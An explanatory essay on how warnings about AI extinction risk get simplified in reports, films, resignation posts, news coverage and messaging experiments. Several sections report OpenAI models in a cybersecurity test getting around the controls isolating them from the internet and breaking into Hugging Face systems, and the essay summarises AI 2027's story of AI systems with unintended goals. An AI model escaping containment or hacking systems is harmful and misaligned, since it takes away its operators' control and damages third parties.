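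Government involvement could also push the report toward cautious wording. Opinio Juris describes the first edition as carefully crafted for scientific and political consensus, and the writers aren't allowed to recommend policies. But panel members can't block a sentence, because Bengio makes the final decision. Governments have more power at the IPCC, because they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

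Bengio is much blunter when he speaks for himself. The report calls loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood", while he told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". When a UN scientific panel that he co-chairs released its preliminary report in July 2026, he warned that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Some of the contrast may come from pressure to use wording that many people could accept. But he spoke to the Security Council almost ten months after the report's cut-off for evidence, and he was asking governments to act, which the report's rules do not allow it to do.

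## AI 2027 and the September 2026 warnings: forecasts retold as predictions

The International AI Safety Report breaks down loss of control into conditions. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in April 2025, turns it into a story with dates. In the story, companies build AI agents, people lose their jobs, AI systems speed up research on better AI systems, governments tighten security, and the systems turn out to have goals that nobody intended. The people in charge must then choose whether to slow down or race ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also reviewed Kurzgesagt's script about AI, was the lead author, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

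### One story with a date in its title

The dates came from a forecasting model and the authors' judgment. A scenario this detailed is unlikely to come true as a whole, even if each part is reasonable. Suppose a story has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8 to the power of 8, or about 17%. Yet detail often makes a story seem more likely to readers. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people can rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts.

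The title "AI 2027" makes this confusion worse because the year looks like a prediction. The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, but their middle estimates were somewhat later. To use invented figures, if 2027 had a 20% chance and every other year had a lower one, 2027 would be the best single guess but would still have an 80% chance of being wrong.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argued in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* that the scenario deserved attention because Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2021 had held up well, his co-author Eli Lifland was among the world's top forecasters, and the team had run dozens of war games. Those are better reasons to read *AI 2027* than to believe its ending, because nobody yet has a track record of forecasting superintelligence.

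### A film that people watched

80,000 Hours released a video about the scenario in July 2025, the first long film of its new video program. The team looks for stories it can attach technical points to, and it thinks this one did well partly because viewers wanted to know what happened next.

The film took about nine weeks to make, with three or four weeks for the outline and script, three days for filming and four and a half weeks for editing. Colleagues, volunteers and technical advisers comment on the team's scripts, and the writers were still changing this one at the last minute. Whether the advisers question the scenario itself depends on who they are, as it does with Kurzgesagt's reviewers.

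The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 8.9 million by December 2025 and later passed 10 million. Counting staff time, it cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour watched.

On average, people watched 29% of the film, or about ten minutes. Many will therefore have missed any caveat that came late.

The team credited the film's success to its topic, its cinematic look, its presenter and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails. About 97% of the people who rated the film liked it, though some commenters called it speculative or alarmist. A second film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and drew 2.7 million views. The makers guessed that viewers were less likely to share it and that its emotional climax was weaker.

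These figures don't measure what viewers understood. The makers acknowledged they had little idea who was watching or whether the film changed anyone's behavior. They wanted people to act on what they had learned, but weren't sure what viewers should do.

### The missing caveats

One critic argued that the film should have given far more prominence to three caveats. First, the conclusions depend on the authors' intuitions, so viewers who don't share or trust those intuitions have little reason to accept the conclusions. Second, the authors' modeling choices largely determined the dates, regardless of the data. Third, the model relied on measurements that may not support forecasts at all.

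METR, an organization that tests AI systems, made those measurements. It estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length has doubled roughly every seven months, and forecasters who extend the trend have to decide whether each doubling will take as long as the last.

Suppose agents can do one-hour tasks today and would need to do 1,000-hour tasks to take over most research. Task length would have to double about ten times. The results below assume the first doubling takes seven months.

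| Assumption | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Every doubling takes seven months | 70 months |
| Each takes 10% less time than the one before | 46 months |
| Each takes 20% less time than the one before | 31 months |

All three rows have the same starting point, but the answer ranges from under three years to almost six. A few years of data isn't enough to show which row is right, so the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's judgment. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis went further and argued that using METR's graph to predict what future AI can do was misguided.

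The critic also thought the film implied that most experts agreed with the scenario's main assumptions. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to scale up to human-level general intelligence. In a 2023 survey, researchers' middle estimates for such systems were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's date. AI has advanced so much since then that neither survey is a good guide to what experts think now. But they show that disagreement was large when the film came out, and viewers needed to know that.

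80,000 Hours said at the launch that the film covered some criticisms and counterarguments. That is only a partial answer, because a film can include objections and still leave viewers thinking that the dates were calculated. One sentence near the beginning would have helped: "These dates are the authors' best guesses, and many AI researchers expect all this to take decades longer."

Another critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the film made no argument. Stories often have this weakness. They seldom make their premises explicit, so a viewer may not be able to dispute a particular premise, only to say whether she found the story convincing.

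### Later dates and early events

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected the decisive developments around 2030, with great uncertainty. Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but the new date, like the corrections to "The Uninhabitable Earth", was unlikely to reach most people who had seen the original.

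The most dramatic events in *AI 2027* take place in 2027, so at the end of 2026 it is too early to judge their accuracy. Some of its themes have already appeared in the news. OpenAI acknowledged that models in a cybersecurity test had got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, 2026). Such incidents make the scenario's general concerns more credible, but they are much weaker evidence for its dates or ending, because AI systems also hack computers in many other possible futures.

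### What Jacob Coxon wrote

On September 8, 2026, a much shorter warning reached far more people when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He later spoke admiringly of *AI 2027* in an interview with Wired, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

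Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, soon backed him. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team, and Marks stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed statements by all three. The statements were similar, but their differences were soon overlooked.

| | Outcome | Likelihood | Period |
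|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | No figure | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI "could kill all humans" | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | No figure | Possibly in the next few years |

Coxon was also describing beliefs when he wrote, in his best-known sentence, that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger and Marks were well placed to confirm that people at Anthropic believed this. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since they work at the same company and know the same arguments.

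The sentence was too broad even as a report of beliefs, so the simplification began with Coxon, the original author. He made an exception elsewhere in the thread, where he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", in a passage quoted by Calcalist.

His main argument was less dramatic than that sentence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarized it well: safety researchers do real work, but their work can't overcome the pressure to compete, and companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

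### Why this warning spread

The post had more than 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. According to Lichtenberg, Leike and Sharma were both more senior than Coxon and gave similar warnings.

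Lichtenberg says this was partly because Americans had turned against data centers in the meantime and were readier to hear bad news about AI. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the number of views isn't evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

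Critics suspected the warnings were marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any of his equity. He therefore had one less motive to exaggerate, though he could still be mistaken.

### Where "might" became "will"

The clearest change came after Coxon's interview with Anderson Cooper on CNN. Coxon said there was "a very real possibility" that AI would start improving itself within a year or two. That would begin a phase in which, Hubinger argues, "there is a chance that we could all die". Coxon then added, "That is coming soon."

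On the most natural reading, the researcher meant that the phase of self-improvement was coming soon. The headline of i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns* had him predicting that "the scenario in which we all die is coming soon". This replaced a possible phase that carried a chance of death with a prediction that everyone would die. The article quotes his longer answer, so a reader who continued past the headline could have discovered the difference.

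Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, a page offering a clip of the interview, kept the word "chance" in its title but changed the date, placing the chance of everyone dying "in the immediate future", a phrase Coxon had used about self-improvement.

Other outlets mixed up the deadlines. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" ran to 2036. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) put the longer period in quotation marks in its headline, although the article quotes Coxon correctly. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gave Coxon what seems to be Hubinger's deadline and wrongly called him a safety researcher. The later deadline made the warning sound less urgent, so carelessness explains these errors better than a wish to alarm.

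A broadcast can attribute an estimate to the wrong people. Hubinger had written "I personally think", but on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased this as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which made it sound like a group's estimate. Within the same two minutes, the host seemed to attribute a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, who had given no figure in the statements quoted on the program. Ramkumar partly made up for this by explaining that the fear was about future systems, that the uncertainty was high and that nobody was necessarily calling extinction probable.

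Retellings also dropped qualifying words. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. The Next Web quoted him accurately, then described the company as having no plan and being "not on a path to finding one". Leaving out "yet" and "clearly" makes his doubt read as an admission that the company has failed.

i24NEWS reported that Marks had blamed commercial incentives and preparations for a stock market listing for the failure to slow down. His post mentions commercial incentives but no listing. His other reason, which i24NEWS left out, was that developers believe they are racing less responsible competitors.

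Some reports toned the story down. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) opened with concerns about irresponsible companies and AI's "potential to elude human control", without mentioning extinction. That wording is cautious and accurate, but someone who read only the opening would not have known why the post drew so much attention.

### More than 10% of what?

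Hubinger qualified his figure in several ways, and Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included most of these qualifications. He gave the figure as his personal opinion and, citing Anthropic's latest risk report, considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), which he said was happening faster than the company had thought.

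GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how he had arrived at the number, or how AI might kill everyone. "More than 10%" is a minimum, so someone could use the phrase whether they believed the chance was 11% or 60%. "Roughly 10 percent" turns that minimum into a central estimate.

The figure also depends on both how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people think weaker AI could not cause extinction and that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing it. If one sees a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years and the other sees a 5% chance, their overall risk estimates are 10% and 1%. A news report that gives only these final numbers would make them seem to disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, when they disagree about when it will arrive.

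Reports can also attach the same probability to different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg gives it as the chance of an "AI-driven catastrophe", which many people might survive.

Axios also explains why the numbers shocked people. Researchers in a lab can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but the public hears it as a safety figure, and nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of disaster.

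Both readings are reasonable up to a point. Hubinger's figure deserves less trust than a figure for a plane would, because it comes from judgment rather than from tests and past crashes. But uncertainty isn't reassuring in itself, because regulators would not let a plane fly if its engineers could say only that the risk of a crash was probably above 10%.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had just joined the company's board, avoided some of these problems by giving conditions instead of a number. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and said that "most people could die" if that happened. His warning is as alarming as Hubinger's post, but readers can see which conditions to question.

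### The rebuttals simplified too

Marcus (2026) denied in the headline of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI would kill everyone by 2030, but Coxon hadn't claimed that it would. Even Hubinger could accept the headline without changing his mind, because his estimate could leave nearly a 90% chance of survival over a longer period. Marcus's text is fairer. He wrote that Coxon was telling people humanity "might not be here in five years", and he disagreed with Coxon by telling readers not to worry about that scenario.

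Marcus also sorted Coxon's claims into those that were true, those that were speculative, and those outside Coxon's expertise. Coxon could testify to common thinking at the two companies, though Marcus presumed that not everyone there shared it. Few other accounts drew this distinction.

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, also rejected the claim that AI "will" kill everyone. She introduced Coxon as someone who had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. He had been there only briefly, but he had spent over two years at OpenAI before that, and Marcus complained of false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The length of his job there affects how much he knows about the company but has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

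The biggest distortion was in the title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which presented one employee's estimate of a risk as a company's threat. The article itself quoted Hubinger's post correctly.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and blamed the media for failing to question them. Hubinger's number seemed to him "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". The first part of this complaint is fair, because Hubinger's post gave no derivation. The second part goes too far, because people regularly use probabilities to express degrees of belief about events that have never happened. The Next Web made the same criticism more precisely, writing that such estimates "are not measurements".

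Ball also wrote that when CNN asked how extinction might come about, Coxon pointed only to the Hugging Face break-in. According to i24NEWS, Coxon also described attacks on critical infrastructure and autonomous agents making biological weapons. Zeteo reports him saying that he was scared of AI making itself more intelligent, rather than of what models could already do. Someone who read only Ball would think Coxon had based a forecast of extinction on one hacking incident.

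The two sides left out different facts about that incident. Marks wrote that AI systems had hacked their way out of secure test environments without being asked. He didn't mention that OpenAI had been running its models with reduced safeguards. Ball supplied this context, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who also noted that engineers had accidentally left the models a route to the internet. But he concluded that the AI was not out of control because its operators could have switched it off, "had they been paying attention". That condition weakens his argument, because being able to switch off an AI gives operators little control if they haven't noticed what it is doing.

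Ball titled another article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The title is a joke, but read literally it puts the chance of dying from AI at zero, with as little support as Hubinger gave for his 10%.

### When a shortened warning helps the other side

A warning may have the opposite of its intended effect when people repeat only part of it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives the example "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation of the AI industry". People may repeat only "Superintelligence is coming", which gives investors and company founders a reason to hurry.

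Their best-known case is Sam Altman, who said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The case is imperfect support for the argument because Altman could have read Yudkowsky's warnings in full and still drawn the opposite conclusion. The cause would then be disagreement rather than the shortening of the warnings.

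Anthis and colleagues analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviews show how readily people simplify. One participant told her family only that she sold data. Those who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. One man said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely", so a warning can also fail because people stop listening.

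But the study did not measure whether shortened warnings speed up AI development, as Anthis and colleagues state. They offer this mechanism as a plausible interpretation for others to test.

The reaction to Coxon only partly fits their argument. The most widely repeated phrase was "kill us all", which is harder to use in a sales pitch than "superintelligence is coming". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development, and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty. Yet some people did see the warnings as advertising. Axios found that many saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic's share sale. Ball made a similar point about alarmism in general, saying that a technology that could destroy civilization must be very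 powerful.

The main thing lost from Coxon's thread was his request that researchers at AI companies consider speaking up for different conditions. He had also raised the possibility of a temporary ban. A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that he had nothing to suggest to anyone other than those researchers. Readers who didn't work at an AI company had a reason to be afraid but no idea what to do about it, much like viewers of the *AI 2027* film.

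*AI 2027* is vulnerable in the same way. Its story ends with a choice between slowing down and racing ahead, but someone who remembers only the title will remember a date, which can encourage people to race as easily as it can make them cautious.

Writers can't stop people from shortening their sentences, but they can choose which part comes first. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" becomes an advertisement if cut at the comma. "We need strict regulation before anyone builds superintelligence" still calls for strict regulation without its last four words. The second version also drops the first's unsupported prediction that superintelligence will arrive.

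## Experiments on messages about AI and human extinction

Nobody can say how much Jacob Coxon's post changed people's minds, because there was no comparable group that had not seen it. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have tested other messages about AI and extinction on smaller audiences, sometimes with a control group. They mostly measured whether people became more worried about AI or more willing to do something about it.

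### Asking people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, ran an early experiment on 500 American and Dutch adults. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that the participants, in ten groups of 50, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards.

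No group saw unrelated material, so some of the rise may have occurred because people were asked the same question twice by someone with an obvious interest in the subject. The Observatory also counted how many people raised their estimates and treated a lower estimate as no effect. By that rule, if 40 of 100 people raised their estimates and 40 lowered them, the material would count as having raised awareness in 40% of readers. The change in the average estimate avoids this problem because it includes the decreases.

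Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study with 20 friends and relatives and 80 paid participants. Each person read one of four short texts and then said whether it had changed their views. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

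Wilson's answer options favored this result. Participants could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so 60% of people clicking at random would have reported more concern. Few people answer at random, but a list weighted this way also suggests which answer is expected. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest of the four texts, though the differences between them were not significant (p = 0.18).

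In March 2026, Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. According to their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, about 180 people attended and 89 completed the surveys both before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

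The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and those figures are the midpoints of neighboring ones. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Experts may have been better able to judge the counterarguments Kestin had put to Soares on stage, but two people are too few to show this.

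People also became more confident in their estimates, especially newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive talk can raise confidence even if its conclusion is wrong. The audience was also unusual, since 93% already agreed before the talk that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll.

### Fear, hope and efficacy

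Johanna Roniger ran a study with a stronger design for her master's dissertation at Oxford, which she describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One article focused on the dangers, one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

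| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one; 9% gave the top rating after the fearful article, compared with 2% in the control group |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher after all three articles than in the control group; no significant difference between the articles |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article had the strongest effect |
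| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Higher after the fearful and hopeful articles than in the control group, but the effects were small |

The hopeful article alarmed people least, yet its readers supported regulation at least as much as readers of the other articles did. Efficacy information, which tells people what can be done about a danger and whether it works, may explain this. Support was higher among people who thought regulation would be effective and who found their article credible, and the hopeful article scored higher on both measures. But Roniger did not vary efficacy information separately, and people who already favored regulation may have been more willing to believe that it works. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could have produced the results.

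According to an automatic summary posted below Roniger's account, a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". But she had written that the differences between the articles were not significant, so the summary presented a doubtful ranking as a finding. Roniger found it hard to base firm recommendations on the study.

Her results give some support to the Johns Hopkins advice to present a danger as solvable. To follow that advice without promising that a measure will be enough, a writer could say, "Testing AI systems before release could catch some dangerous behavior, though nobody knows how much."

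### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Even if technology executives have become prominent in debates about AI policy, a critic still has to show that talk of extinction made them prominent and that their prominence distracts people from present harms.

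In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a simpler version of the claim, that stories about extinction make individual readers less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject (extinction, present harms or benefits), except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not style.

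The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was inconsistent.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
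| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |

These conclusions take into account the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance alone. Only the drop of 0.42 points fits the distraction argument, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

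The title's claim that the stories "do not distract" is stronger than the evidence supports, since the results make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

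The experiments also can't settle the dispute about politics, because a reader can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and leaves open whether extinction stories shift funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

### Which topics make people want to act

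Campaigners have tested messages about extinction against messages on other subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk, and two partner organizations. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

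In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, which shows differences that ordinary ratings can hide. But some message has to come last, even if every message would have motivated people. Every group also saw messages, so the test can't show whether the extinction messages raised or lowered anyone's willingness to act. Three messages are a small sample of what someone could write about extinction. One odd line about an AI therapist, for example, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could also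 kill enormous numbers of people, did moderately well, so the extinction result doesn't show that people ignore catastrophes in general.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, gives some of the scores for willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for relationships and 14 for extinction. These scores presumably rank the arguments and aren't percentages of readers who would act.

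More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which argument led to the most signatures. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, Social Change Lab reports that action was most strongly associated with anger, rather than fear or anxiety, though this doesn't show that making people angry would make them act.

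The jobs theme did much better in the American test, partly because that test had no environmental theme. People in the American focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a reason for political action, which may also help explain the middling British score.

Both organizations wanted results that campaigners could use. Social Change Lab promised evidence to help close a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal for this research on Manifund. The Climate Emergency Fund was among Social Change Lab's recent funders, and the environmental argument ranked first in the trial. Random assignment and a preregistered plan leave less room for bias, but the researchers' choice and wording of the 11 arguments could still introduce it.

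### Why worry and action come apart

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. As a made-up example, suppose 10% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 15% after reading about extinction and 25% after reading about jobs. An experiment with a control group, like Roniger's, would show that the extinction message works, while an experiment that only compared topics would rank it last.

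People can also agree that a danger matters without doing anything about it. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. Yet the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. Hoes and Gilardi's participants likewise thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause the kinds of harm it does now.

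Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to messages about extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI. According to the LessWrong post, their third explanation is that stories about extinction have no hero or victim, but this claim isn't in their paper.

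They also mention that extinction warnings moved them and their colleagues in AI safety to act. They consider such people unusual, but a small group can respond very strongly without changing the average much. Someone who changes career may also matter more to a movement than many people who sign a petition.

The LessWrong post supports its case by comparing about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures against a data center in Pennsylvania. Marching takes much more effort than signing, so the comparison is weak evidence of which cause inspires more commitment.

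Public opinion has also moved since the 2025 test. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's post, 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, though people worried much more about others using AI to do harm. A repeat of the message test might therefore give a different ranking.

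### Making the danger feel real

A real incident may persuade people who distrust predictions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which participants used dials to record their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second, it described how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

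The researchers credit the Hugging Face story, but they had also changed other parts of the script. They replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. They don't report the number of participants or a control group. Someone who moves from "this sounds like a film" to "this is really happening" may have become too confident, because escaping a test environment is only one step toward a catastrophe.

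Participants in the first round also supported six proposed policies, such as incident reports and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophes. Campaigners for those policies, at least, may not need to persuade people about the risk of extinction first.

Personal stories are another way to make a distant danger feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which people write a story about their own lives after a future event, while an AI suggests the next few words. The events were cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), not AI risk. Some participants wrote such a story, some read an expert's story, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

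The personal stories made both dangers feel closer than the expert stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their effect on policy views was less consistent. Compared with the expert stories, the personal stories raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Their effect on support for science funding was not significant when compared with unrelated writing.

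A similar system could probably make an AI catastrophe feel closer to readers. A detailed story about a reader's own street after a disaster can also make that disaster seem more likely, even though the story contains no information about its probability. Researchers who test this with extinction should therefore also ask participants how likely they think extinction is, and compare their answers with the evidence they were given.

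### Concern measured, understanding untested

None of the results on extinction messages show whether people understood the explanation better.

| Study | Compared with | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Otto | The same people beforehand | Perceived risk, views on government's role |
| Wilson | Other texts | Self-reported change in concern and support for regulation |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The same people beforehand | Perceived risk, confidence, priority |
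| Roniger | A control group | Perceived risk, policy support, intention to read or talk |
| Hoes and Gilardi | A control group | Perceived capability, likelihood and impact |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Other messages | Which messages would prompt action |
| Social Change Lab | Other arguments | Willingness to act, a real petition |
| Engagious | An earlier script | Reactions to the script, policy support |

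People in these experiments also answered soon after seeing the message, rather than weeks later. Kestin and Soares, for example, surveyed people at the event.

Several of the researchers treated higher estimates as success without asking whether the new estimates were better. Weather forecasts can be judged by their calibration, meaning that it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, but nobody can check a single estimate of human extinction that way. The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, far below the Harvard audience's 70%, but the surveys took place more than two years apart, and only the Harvard question assumed that companies would proceed unimpeded.

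Even experiments that vary how much people read often measure only concern. Clearer Thinking randomly gave 200 people one-sentence definitions of 16 worries about AI and gave 203 people longer descriptions with examples. Everyone then rated how concerned they were. A longer description might lower someone's concern by correcting a misunderstanding or raise it by adding a vivid example, and researchers can't distinguish these effects using only ratings of concern.

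Researchers can test understanding. For the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which is about bias in AI rather than extinction, researchers asked 250 people nine questions about AI before and after showing them one of five short definitions. Scores improved, but everyone saw a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

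Two of the nine statements were that AI results are always accurate, which is plainly false, and that AI can develop a consciousness, which philosophers dispute. A test about extinction would include many more disputed statements, so its questions would have to be about what a text says rather than whether it is true.

### Choosing a topic for its power to mobilize

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction, but they advise campaigners to talk to the public about jobs and children instead. They reason that politicians act on issues voters rank highly, and voters rank AI low. Concern about jobs and children could raise AI's ranking. Laws passed in response might require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, which would also reduce catastrophic risks.

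They call this last step "spillover" and admit that it might not happen. A campaign about children could end with age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. The LessWrong post gives a more encouraging example from Britain, where the death of the teenager Molly Russell drew attention to harmful material on Instagram and helped lead to a broad law on online safety. But its author says the "least proven claim" in the argument is that such rules overlap with those needed for advanced AI.

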